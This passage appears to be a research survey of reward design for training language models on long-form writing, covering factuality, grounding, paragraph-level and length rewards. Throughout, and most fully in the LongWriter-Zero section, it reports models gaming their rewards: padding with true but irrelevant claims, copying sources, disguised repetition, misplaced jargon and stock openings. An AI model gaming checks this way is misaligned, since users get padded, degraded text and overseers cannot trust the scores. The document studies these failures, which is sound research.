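Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built the best-known reward of this kind at Meta. They had seen a model answer "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward has three parts:

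$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer})$$

The first part is nearly the share of claims that are true. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero and slightly favours detail, since an answer with no false claims scores 0.5 with one true claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. The second part rewards each true claim, but rewards the fiftieth less than the fifth. The third part compares the answer with one the original model wrote for the same question.

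The detail reward's effect on the incentive to add claims depends on $\lambda$. If an answer has 40 claims and 29 are true, adding another claim raises the first part of the reward on average only if the claim has at least a 71% chance of being true. For the first two parts together, the threshold is about 70% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 62% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the reward and tested it on six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often a different judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

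| Reward | True claims as share of all | True claims per answer | False or unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
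| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers less relevant. It did not make them less detailed here, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen that problem in other experiments. Adding the detail reward raised both the share and the number of true claims, but the judge rated the answers much lower. The model had added general statements that were true and easy to support but had little to do with the question. The relevance reward fixed this but lowered precision by one or two points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version without the detail reward as their main model, so the reward meant to prevent short answers turned out to be unnecessary.

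They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. To keep the model from learning to favor short answers, they used only pairs in which the answers differed in length by at most 10%. The trained model gave slightly more detail than the original and reached 67.8% precision, but its win rate was 37.8%. Matching the lengths preserved the amount of detail but did not improve relevance.

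### An independent check

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including this one, but could not reproduce any of them in full. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method and applied the same tests, almost none of the results were significantly better than the original model's.

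With the Meta reward, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and true claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9. These results are only weak evidence against the original finding, because the rerun used a tenth of the published training and updated only a small adapter.

Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, even with its relevance part included, because the accuracy part outweighed that part. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this reward. The rate ranged from 36% to 46% across the methods that wrote full answers, so this does not show that training increased such claims. People who checked the relevance labels agreed with only 55% of the decisions to remove a claim as irrelevant, so the true rates are probably lower.

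Their tests also include an extreme case of misleading precision. FAITH, a method designed around short answers, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but averaged only 0.6 claims per biography. The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. Checking the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about twenty points, because a true claim that the article omits counts as unsupported. A policy trained on such a score therefore learns what the source mentions as well as what is true.

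### One verdict on the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward with no partial credit. The reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier checks the whole answer at once rather than listing its claims, which made scoring two to four times faster. The paper compares this reward with VeriScore by training two Qwen3 models with GRPO. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both rewards as baselines.

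| Model and reward | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 38.4 | 11.7 |
| All or nothing | 37.7% | 43.0 | 12.5 |

The cruder reward removed more errors and lowered general answer quality (the last two columns) far less. The larger model mostly stopped guessing on biographies, where its claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer while its correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

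This result is surprising at first, because an all-or-nothing reward gives the model an even stronger reason to write less. Each additional claim is another chance to fail, and an answer that admits ignorance always passes. Only the drift penalty discourages this, and when Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened it, the model did produce very short, uninformative answers.

With the all-or-nothing reward, padding cannot make up for an error. If one claim in ten is false, the share of true claims is 0.90, and adding ten safe platitudes raises it to 0.95. Under the all-or-nothing reward, both versions score 0 until the model corrects or drops the false claim. The usual problem with such rewards is that nearly every draft fails, but this did not stop the model from learning, possibly also because dropping a false claim is easy.

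Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three intermediate designs. The first converted VeriScore to pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5, the second rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, and the third had the same verifier grade answers from 0 to 10. All three led to worse answers. Under the second, the model wrote true but less relevant statements, and under the third, it exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Neither a pass-or-fail score nor a test for contradictions was therefore enough alone. Judging the whole answer strictly gave the best results.

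Both rewards were given once, at the end of the answer, and differed in how finely they graded it, so this result doesn't show that dense rewards are worse in general. As Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their use of VeriScore, it also had no separate reward for relevance, which had restored answer quality in the Meta experiments. A test for contradictions misses any false claim that the retrieved documents don't discuss.

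### Copying as a way to be right

When the model has sources in front of it, there is an easier way to be accurate. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, returned to the question set behind the experiment by Wu and colleagues with a much newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They rewarded the share of an answer's sentences that the supplied passages support. A copied sentence almost always passes. In human labels on another set of answers, 12.2% of sentences in the model's own words lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the pass rates of copied sentences and the model's own, the reward is

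$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With those human figures, an answer with no copying scores 0.88 on average and a fully copied answer scores 0.98, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable. The table shows the training results.

| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Answers matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
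| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The plain reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers became almost useless. Each penalty limited copying but left other easy ways to earn the reward. With the drift penalty, copying stopped increasing, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty, which subtracted a multiple of the copied share, led the model to decline most questions. Empty sentences such as "The song was released" also became common, because the question alone supports them.

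Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, changes what earns the reward. A sentence gets credit only if less than half of it is copied, the question alone does not already support it, and the passages do. If the checker gives a probability $p$ that the passages support the sentence, the credit is

$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

which is 0 up to $p = 0.5$, 0.85 at $p = 0.9$ and 1 at certainty. The program then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of sampled answers, where GRPO would compare answers. In one example, an answer contained a copied sentence, an empty one and a sound one, all with support. Under GRPO each had an advantage of +0.5. Under the new method the sound sentence had +1 and the other two −1.

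Across four models and five sets of questions, this lowered the share of unsupported sentences among those the model wrote itself by a median of 38%, and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. Copying and refusals fell in every case. Human annotators working without the automatic checker found 24.8% of the trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training.

A simpler sentence reward, close to the accuracy reward of Wu and colleagues, did better than these figures suggest. Averaged over the five question sets, it left fewer unsupported sentences than Authored-Sentence Credit on three of the four models. But on every question set, models trained with it copied more than they had before training. Scoring each sentence separately does not stop a model from copying if copied sentences still earn the full reward.

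The new reward also has gaps. It counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, though Pham and colleagues found fewer near-copies after training in most cases. A sentence that introduces a topic or links two points may make no claim that the passages could support, so it earns no credit and the update makes it less likely. That may not matter in a hundred-word answer, but a long report needs such sentences. Refusals also earn nothing, and the trained models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

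## Rewards on paragraphs

A paragraph is long enough for a judge to rate how well it argues and how it fits the text before it, and a report has several, so the model still gets more than one reward. The judge can also credit sentences that link two points, which make no claim to check on their own. Xu and colleagues developed a training method that rewards paragraphs, and it produced higher-scoring reports than a document-level reward did. However, their experiments don't establish how much of the gain came from rewarding paragraphs instead of whole documents, and the method gives a paragraph no credit for setting up later ones.

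### Eight candidates for the same place

The training data consist of 1,378 reports, each with a query and a fixed outline of three to six headings. A "paragraph" here is all the text under one heading, about 1,480 tokens on average, so it is closer to a section. The policy receives the query, the outline, the heading of the section to write next and a reference version of the preceding sections, then writes eight candidates for that section.

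Gemini-2.5-Flash then gives each candidate three scores from 0 to 5, for whether it keeps to its heading (adherence), follows smoothly from the text before it (coherence), and answers the query (relevance). The reward is their unweighted average. The program then computes advantages as in GRPO, but the group consists of eight versions of one section instead of eight whole reports.

All eight candidates follow the same text, and the episode ends with the candidate, so neither the quality of the opening nor later sections can explain the differences between candidates. This removes all the noise that other paragraphs add to a document's total score. In effect, the policy trains on 6,163 short writing tasks instead of 1,378 long ones.

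### Results on research reports

Xu and colleagues tested the method on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 demanding research questions, and gave every model the same reference documents for each question. They compared it with GRPO using a single score for the whole document. They also tried best-of-eight, in which the original model writes eight candidates without any further training and the judge picks one.

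| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| Best of eight | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| Document-level reward | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| Paragraph reward, one overall score | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| Paragraph reward, three scores | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

The full method did best on all three models, but training on document scores was not a strong baseline. It barely improved Qwen3-32B, and on Qwen3-8B it did worse than picking the best of eight outputs from the untrained model.

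The gain on Qwen3-32B came mostly from the three criteria. Moving from a document score to one overall score per paragraph added 0.45 points, and replacing the overall score with the three criteria added another 2.36. On the two smaller models, the two changes contributed about equally.

With one of the three criteria removed, Qwen3-32B scored 36.36 without adherence, 36.04 without coherence and 35.03 without relevance. All three results are below the 36.48 it reached with a single overall score as the reward, and the last is below the untrained model's. A judge that gives an overall score probably considers relevance anyway, whereas a rubric without relevance lets the model drift from the question. That could explain why two criteria do worse than one overall score, but not why adding the third raises the result by 2.5 to 3.8 points. Without figures for the spread between training runs,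 chance is hard to rule out.

Xu and colleagues interpret the same results as showing that each criterion has its own role, with coherence mainly supporting readability and adherence mainly supporting instruction following. But removing relevance lowered both readability and instruction following more than removing coherence or adherence did.

### Smaller units or better timing

The document-level run also used a different judging prompt, with one score for usability, relevance and fluency, so the main comparison changes both the criteria and the unit of reward. A control run on Qwen3-8B helps to separate the two. It scored every paragraph on adherence, coherence and relevance, but assigned the sum of the scores to the whole document. The table also includes WritingBench, a test of varied writing instructions.

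| Reward for Qwen3-8B | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| One document score | 33.42 | 63.7 |
| Paragraph scores, paid as a total at the end | 34.16 | 68.8 |
| Paragraph scores, each paid to its own paragraph | 35.61 | 70.6 |

Rewarding each paragraph separately accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement on DeepResearch Bench but only about a quarter on WritingBench, where most of the improvement came from a more informative judgment of the same text.

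Xu and colleagues enlarged the groups in the control run to reduce noise. The control run still did worse, so they conclude that document-level rewards fail because they misassign credit, not just because they are noisy. The control can't establish this, because a larger group gives a better estimate of the average score but doesn't remove the noise that a draft's other paragraphs add to its total. Much of the misassigned credit is that noise.

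### Stability and cost

Without a drift penalty, the document-level run on Qwen3-8B collapsed around step 80. With the penalty, it stayed stable but leveled off at a quality score of about 3.3 on held-out prompts, while the paragraph method reached about 4.3. The paragraph runs also used a drift penalty, so the document-level run with the penalty is the fairer comparison. In one published example, the document-level model wrote dense blocks of text where the paragraph-level model used lists. Its raw outputs also sometimes contained stray formatting markers or repeated passages. A single final score therefore didn't prevent degenerate writing, although it gives the model fewer separate reward terms to exploit.

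Each training step took 52.8 seconds with paragraph rewards and 45.2 seconds with document rewards. The paragraph run reached its target quality in 300 steps, or 4.4 hours, while the document run was still unstable after 450 steps and 5.6 hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that the paragraph method used 1.16 times as many tokens in total as the document method, but they seem to leave out the text that the document-level policy writes. That text is about 6,400 tokens per report, compared with 1,480 for a single section, so the paragraph method would probably use fewer tokens in a full count.

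### How many pieces to reward

In a further experiment on Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues varied the number of pieces into which they divided a report.

| Pieces | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.26 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 35.64 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 36.95 | 67.4 |
| 8 | 33.20 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 33.58 | 64.3 |

The paper argues that with two pieces, each reward still covers too much text to show what went wrong. With eight or ten, the pieces are too small and the document loses coherence. At those sizes, the method did about as well on DeepResearch Bench as using a single score for the whole document.

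The outlines might also explain the drop. The training reports had at most six headings, so dividing one into eight or ten pieces probably requires cutting sections in the middle. The adherence score measures whether a text keeps to its heading, which is a poor test for half a section. If that is the cause, the best number of pieces depends on the document's structure, and a forty-page report might need many more than six.

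The best result in this experiment, 36.95, is higher than the 35.61 in the main results for the same model. Part of the gap is expected, because the main training reports averaged a little over four sections, and four pieces scored 35.64 in this experiment. But the main model did better on WritingBench, scoring 70.6 when no model in this experiment got above 67.4, so the two sets of runs must also differ in some other way. The table's columns are probably mislabeled, because its insight scores are between 42 and 44, compared with 29.56 in the main results, although the overall scores are similar. The rise from two pieces to six appears on both benchmarks and is plausible, but the exact peak is uncertain.

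### What a second judge and human readers found

The same Gemini model supplied the training rewards and evaluated the finished reports. A policy that had learned what this model scores highly would therefore do well in the evaluation even if its writing hadn't improved as much. Xu and colleagues checked for this by having a Qwen model evaluate the three versions of Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Overall, Gemini | Overall, Qwen | Insight, Gemini | Insight, Qwen |
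|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.49 | 33.95 | 22.73 | 31.47 |
| Document-level reward | 33.42 | 35.01 | 26.41 | 31.25 |
| Paragraph reward | 35.61 | 36.20 | 29.56 | 31.46 |

The ranking by overall score stayed the same, but the gain over the untrained model shrank from 6.1 points to 2.3, and the gain in insight disappeared. Something is also wrong with the Qwen figures. The overall score rose by 2.25 points, yet none of the four qualities behind it rose by more than 0.82, which is impossible if the overall score is an average with fixed weights.

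Human readers also preferred the paragraph method, but by less than the paper's headline figures suggest. Three annotators ranked the reports from the three versions of the model for each of the 100 questions, without ties. The published mean ranks are 1.84 for the paragraph reward, 2.41 for the document reward and 2.72 for the untrained model. These cannot all be correct, because they add up to 6.97 and the mean ranks of three reports ranked without ties must add up to 6.

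The paper's appendix makes it possible to correct them. The paragraph version beat the document version in 56% of comparisons and the untrained one in 60%, and the document version beat the untrained one in 56%. A report's rank is one plus the number of reports ranked above it, so the mean ranks should be

$$1 + 0.44 + 0.40 = 1.84, \qquad 1 + 0.56 + 0.44 = 2.00, \qquad 1 + 0.60 + 0.56 = 2.16$$

The first figure matches the published one, and the three now add up to 6, so the lead over the document-level reward is 0.16 of a rank, not 0.57. A 56% win rate would arise by chance about 4% of the time if all 300 comparisons were independent. Three people judged each set of reports, so the comparisons weren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that.

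### Credit for preparing what follows

Training each section only on its own reward removes noise, but it also removes any reason to leave good material for later sections. Suppose a report on bank failures has one excellent case study that belongs in the third section. If a candidate for the first section uses it, that candidate may get the best score in its group, and the third section must then repeat the case study or omit it. As with a badly defined term, the coherence score would penalize the later section even though the earlier one caused the problem.

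In this method, the policy never receives even that penalty, because during training the third section follows the reference text, not the policy's own first section. The policy therefore doesn't face the consequences of its earlier choices until it writes a full report. The outline limits the damage, because the model can see what is coming and the adherence score discourages straying from the heading. This may be enough for a report with separate sections, but it offers less protection in a long argument or a story.

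Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, measured the downside of purely local credit in image description. They first placed three, five or seven unrelated photographs side by side and had the model describe each one. Giving each description its own advantage worked better than giving them all the average advantage, and the benefit was largest with seven photographs. They then tested scientific figures with several labeled parts, where the captions depend on one another. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

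| Credit | Score of the full caption | Average score of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| Each part separately | 0.418 | 0.411 |
| Half of each | 0.427 | 0.411 |

Separate credit improved the parts but not the caption as a whole. An equal mixture of separate and whole-caption credit kept that improvement and gave the best full captions. In comparisons by a judge model, the mixture beat separate credit by 17.5 percentage points and whole-caption credit by 8.5. Captions are much shorter than reports, but this is the most direct evidence that local credit alone is not enough when the parts of a text depend on each other.

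Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*, used a similar mixture for the introductions of research papers. Their model writes four parts (background, problem, method and contributions), each as a short outline followed by the text. Each outline and text has its own reward, based largely on similarity to the published introduction. The advantage for each outline or text is 70% local and 30% based on the whole introduction.

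On Qwen3-8B, the combined evaluation score was 84.7 with the mixture, 83.9 without the whole-text reward and 80.6 without the local advantages, but most of that score consists of automatic measures close to the training rewards. A judge model rated both writing quality and factual consistency higher without the whole-text reward, and on Qwen2.5-7B it rated both higher without the local advantages. The judge's ratings therefore don't clearly support the mixture.

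Simply adding up local scores can reduce factual consistency, as one of their comparison runs shows. Qwen2.5-7B trained with plain GRPO on the total wrote introductions more similar to the published ones than any other version did, but the judge rated their factual consistency 2.26, compared with 4.42 for a model that had only learned to imitate examples. The same training caused no such drop in Qwen3-8B.

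### Fixed outlines and rewards for outlines

A fixed outline prevents the model from earning more reward by adding sections, because the number of sections is set in advance and each section is compared only with other versions of itself. The model can still earn more by padding a section if the judge favors long answers, since none of the three scores directly penalizes length.

The disadvantage is that the model can't improve a bad plan. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) argues that writers often find gaps in a plan only while drafting, and describes a system that revises its outline as it writes. In a test on DeepResearch Bench, a large untrained model scored 50.72 when it revised its outline and 49.90 when it kept a detailed fixed outline. The difference is small, but it suggests that keeping the outline fixed makes reports slightly worse.

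A model that can keep adding sections must also learn when to stop. *AgentCPM-Report* uses examples in which a stronger model kept expanding a report past the point of usefulness. It treats the highest-scoring version as the right place to stop and rewards the policy for stopping there. Other rewards cover the outline, the searches and the writing of each section. The last stage of training uses only the quality of the finished report. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.73 after imitation, 48.81 after training on the separate skills and 50.11 after the last stage. Because the stages came one after another, some of the later gains may reflect more training. These scores are also not comparable with the 38.84 of Xu and colleagues, whose models worked from a fixed set of documents and couldn't search.

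Designers can also reward an outline before the model writes any of the text. *Meow* (2025), a system for planning academic surveys, treats an outline as a tree of headings and counts the edits that would turn the model's tree into that of a published survey:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{number of headings in the larger outline}}$$

If the published outline has 20 headings and the model's has the same 20 plus 20 more, the reward is 0.5, so padding the outline lowers the reward. But the published outline is only one of many sensible plans, and an equally good outline that is organized differently also gets a low reward.

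*OUTLINEFORGE* (Bao, He and Yang, 2026) treats each change to an outline, such as moving a heading or expanding a section, as an action. A complete paper takes 200 to 300 of these edits. The paper describes rewards for scientific correctness, coherence and accurate citation, but gives no formula for them and doesn't compare them with a single final reward. The fine-tuned models learned by repairing real papers that a program had damaged. The system scored higher than two earlier survey generators on F1, which combines precision and recall. It did so even with GPT-4o-mini, which had no special training, so the step-by-step editing probably explains much of the improvement. The experiments don't show whether rewarding each edit helps.

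### Predicting the next chapter

Stories have neither a standard outline nor a checkable answer, but there are plenty of good ones to learn from. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used 30 recent novels to build a reward that needs no judge. The policy reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about them and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then measures how much the plan helps to predict the chapter that the author actually wrote:

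$$I = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(\text{chapter} \mid \text{story, plan})}{\text{PPL}(\text{chapter} \mid \text{story})}\right)$$

PPL is perplexity, so lower is better. If the plan reduces it from 20 to 19.7, the improvement $I$ is 1.5%. The reward is 0 when $I$ is below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 at 2% or more. The thresholds are low because useful plans are rare at first. Before training, the average plan made the chapter slightly harder to predict.

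The policy can't raise this reward by making the chapter longer, because the chapter is already written. The reward may also capture some of the preparation for later events that a backward-looking coherence score misses. A novelist who knows the ending plants clues in earlier chapters, and a plan that anticipates those clues makes the real chapter easier to predict. But a plan for an equally good but different chapter earns little or nothing.

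Gurung and Lapata had the frozen model write chapters from the plans and asked people who work in creative writing to compare them. From these judgments, they estimated that readers would prefer chapters based on the trained model's plans 76.5% of the time over chapters written without a plan, and 64.7% of the time over chapters based on an untrained model's plans. Each estimate rests on about 20 comparisons, so the second could easily be due to chance. The improvement in prediction correlated with readers' preferences at 0.33, which makes it a real but weak proxy for quality. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the author's chapter to the generated ones.

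## Length, format and repetition terms for whole documents

Some requirements apply to a whole document, such as having the requested length and format and not repeating itself. A program can check these once the text is finished, and designers often add a reward for each to a judge's score. These rewards arrive only at the end, but they are still intermediate rewards because each covers one quality that the designer chose by hand. The best-documented example is LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write texts of several thousand words. It scored well on its developers' tests but learned to reach the target length by repeating itself, and a repetition check caught only some of this. Some later systems use similar rewards with better results, though the experiments don't show how much each reward contributes.

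### Summaries trained on word overlap

The risk of rewarding a surface measure was clear well before today's models. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small network to summarize news articles in about 50 words. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

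| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reference summaries | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE scores but the worst ratings. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One about a Formula 1 race ended in isolated words such as "In" and "And" but scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. When Paulus and colleagues rewarded ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, almost every summary ran to the maximum length, and many broke off abruptly.

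Continuing to train on reference summaries alongside the reward repaired the damage. This works much like a drift penalty because it keeps the output close to human-written text. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) instead added two more rewards, one for covering the important words and one for logical entailment. The combination beat a ROUGE reward alone on all four automatic measures. Human raters preferred the combined model's summaries to those of an earlier model, but didn't compare them with those of the model trained on ROUGE alone.

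### The three rewards of LongWriter-Zero

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, on requests for long writing from real chatbot conversations. The training used GRPO with three rewards and no drift penalty.

The first is for length. Before training, another language model estimates a suitable range for each request, from $L_{\text{lower}}$ to $L_{\text{upper}}$ words. If the request names a number, the range extends 10% either side of it, so a 3,000-word essay should have between 2,700 and 3,300 words. A text $o$ then earns

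$$r_{\text{length}}(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its length is within the range} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{len}(o)}{L_{\text{lower}}} & \text{if it is too short} \\[8pt] \dfrac{L_{\max} - \text{len}(o)}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{upper}}} & \text{if it is too long} \end{cases}$$

An essay of 1,350 words, half the lower limit, earns a reward of 0.5. The reward usually falls more slowly above the upper limit. If $L_{\max}$ is 12,000 words, for example, the reward drops to 0.5 at 7,650 words.

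The second reward is a writing score from a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on human preferences. The third checks that the output has exactly one planning segment followed by one answer, and penalizes passages that overlap in meaning. Wu, Bai and colleagues included the overlap penalty because a model can easily reach the target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

The program normalizes each reward within the group of drafts and averages the three advantages:

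$$A_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\right)$$

This stops a reward with a large numerical scale from dominating, but it also gives the hand-chosen terms a lot of influence. Suppose a group has only two drafts of the 3,000-word essay, a sound text of 1,350 words and the same text written out twice. The sound draft has an advantage of −1 for length and +1 for writing, and the doubled draft has the reverse. If the third reward doesn't detect the copying, both drafts average 0, however strongly the writing score favors the sound one. If it does, the sound draft averages +1/3 and the doubled one −1/3. If the policy rewords the second half enough to pass the repetition check, both average 0 again. If the rewording also removes the sound draft's lead in writing score, the padded draft has the higher average.

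### What the results show about the rewards

Wu, Bai and colleagues tested the model on Arena-Write, their own set of 100 writing requests, and on WritingBench, which scores texts from 1 to 10. On Arena-Write, a judge model compares each text with texts from six other models, and the wins and losses determine an Elo rating, the kind used in chess.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Arena-Write | WritingBench |
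|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | 1447 | 8.69 |
| Without continued pretraining | 1221 | 8.12 |
| Without continued pretraining or planning | 668 | 8.04 |
| Imitation of synthetic long texts, no reinforcement learning | 964 | 8.08 |

"Planning" means the model reasons through the task before writing. "Continued pretraining" means it was first trained on another 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, articles and reports. The third row is the most direct test of the three rewards, and its model scored below the imitation model on both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning scored higher than imitation only when the model also planned. Continued pretraining then added 226 points, compared with only 7 for the imitation model.

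Every run uses the length, writing and format rewards, so we can't tell from the results whether adding the two hand-chosen terms, length and format, improved on the writing reward alone.

The choice of judges is another weakness. Qwen2.5-72B is both the basis of the writing reward and the judge on Arena-Write, and the WritingBench scorer is a smaller Qwen2.5 model. A policy that had learned to write what Qwen2.5 models score highly would do well on both benchmarks. The comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 are better evidence. On about 200 user requests, LongWriter-Zero's win rates against six leading models of the time ranged from 62% to 98%. Three human annotators also preferred its texts to those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, two much larger models, although they called more ties than GPT-4.1 did.

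### How the model got around the checks

The first version of Wu, Bai and colleagues' paper, from June 2025, describes two kinds of reward hacking. The policy used repetition as the easiest way to reach the target length. A penalty on overlapping sentences caught blatant copies, but paraphrased or slightly altered ones could pass. The writing score also favored certain impressive terms, and the policy inserted phrases such as "quantum entanglement" where they made no sense.

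A later version also reports that the policy began some texts with stock openings such as "Early morning..." because these reliably earned high writing scores. It describes stronger safeguards, including a multi-stage repetition detector that checks for repeated patterns as well as repeated sentences. According to Wu, Bai and colleagues, the safeguards substantially reduced the most common faults but did not eliminate them. Slightly altered repeats still appeared despite penalties on overlapping sentences and repeated word sequences.

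The paper doesn't count any of these faults, so the effect of the safeguards is hard to judge. Both versions report the same main scores, so it's unclear whether the stronger checks changed the tested model or only its description. The length reward encourages padding, but the stock openings and misplaced jargon came from the learned writing score, which was meant to measure overall quality.

### A retest on short stories

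In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) tested LongWriter-Zero and their own 9-billion-parameter model on 180 story requests. GPT-5.4 scored the stories without seeing the requested length, using a rubric with possible totals from −159 to 108.

| Words requested | LongWriter-Zero: length relative to request | LongWriter-Zero: quality | POLARIS-9B: length relative to request | POLARIS-9B: quality |
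|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 2.55 | 10.4 | 1.09 | 57.7 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 3.52 | −27.2 | 0.98 | 55.8 |
| 3,000–4,000 | 2.98 | −33.7 | 0.91 | 58.6 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 1.88 | −38.2 | 0.91 | 50.7 |
| 6,000–8,000 | 1.32 | −32.9 | 0.83 | 45.7 |
| 8,000–12,000 | 1.03 | −41.2 | 0.72 | 44.1 |

LongWriter-Zero wrote roughly 10,000 words for all but the shortest requests, regardless of the length the prompt asked for. In a typical story, 58% of the lines were exact copies of earlier lines. Exact copying is the simplest form of repetition, and an overlap check should catch it easily.

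The length formula doesn't explain the overshoot. With $L_{\max}$ at 12,000 words, an 11,000-word story written for a 2,500-word request would earn a length reward of only about 0.11. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that their prompts differ from LongWriter-Zero's training prompts, which they say asked for 10,000 words or more. That is hard to reconcile with training requests taken from ordinary chatbot conversations, but the prompts may still have been unfamiliar in other ways. Repetition also depended heavily on length. On two other benchmarks, where LongWriter-Zero's texts averaged about 3,000 words, its repetition penalties were 0.11 and 0.13, compared with 0.69 on the stories.

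Rajendhran and colleagues say that their diagnosis doesn't apply to the benchmarks LongWriter-Zero was built for, and a second retest was more favorable. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that the model scored 80.3 out of 100 on WritingBench, which is strong but below the scores of OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a newer DeepSeek-R1. Its weakest area was literature and art, at 76.1, and its best was education, at 83.6. The model seems much better suited to practical documents than to fiction.

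### Length and repetition terms in newer systems

POLARIS-9B's training also used hand-designed terms, so its results are evidence that such terms don't always lead to padding. Its main reward was a judge's rubric score, scaled to a maximum of 1, from which Rajendhran and colleagues subtracted penalties for repetition, wrong length and nearly empty output. For a 3,000-word request, a story of 2,550 to 3,750 words receives no length penalty. Across the whole story, the repetition penalty counts only the share of repeated four-word sequences above 8%, which leaves room for names and stock phrases. It also penalizes any four-word sequence that recurs within a short stretch of text, and any duplicate line.

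Repetition also reduces the quality reward, which falls to zero once the repetition penalty reaches 0.8. A story with a penalty of 0.69, the average for LongWriter-Zero, would keep about 13% of its quality reward and lose another 1.04 points, which is more than the best possible story can earn. Good writing elsewhere in the text can't make up for that loss, whereas in LongWriter-Zero's own reward, which averages three advantages, a high writing score could offset a failed repetition check.

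POLARIS-9B's repetition penalty on the 180 stories was 0.002. Two human readers preferred its texts to those of the untrained model in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But Rajendhran and colleagues trained each version only once and never removed the reward terms one at a time, so the low repetition may come from the better starting model or the judge.

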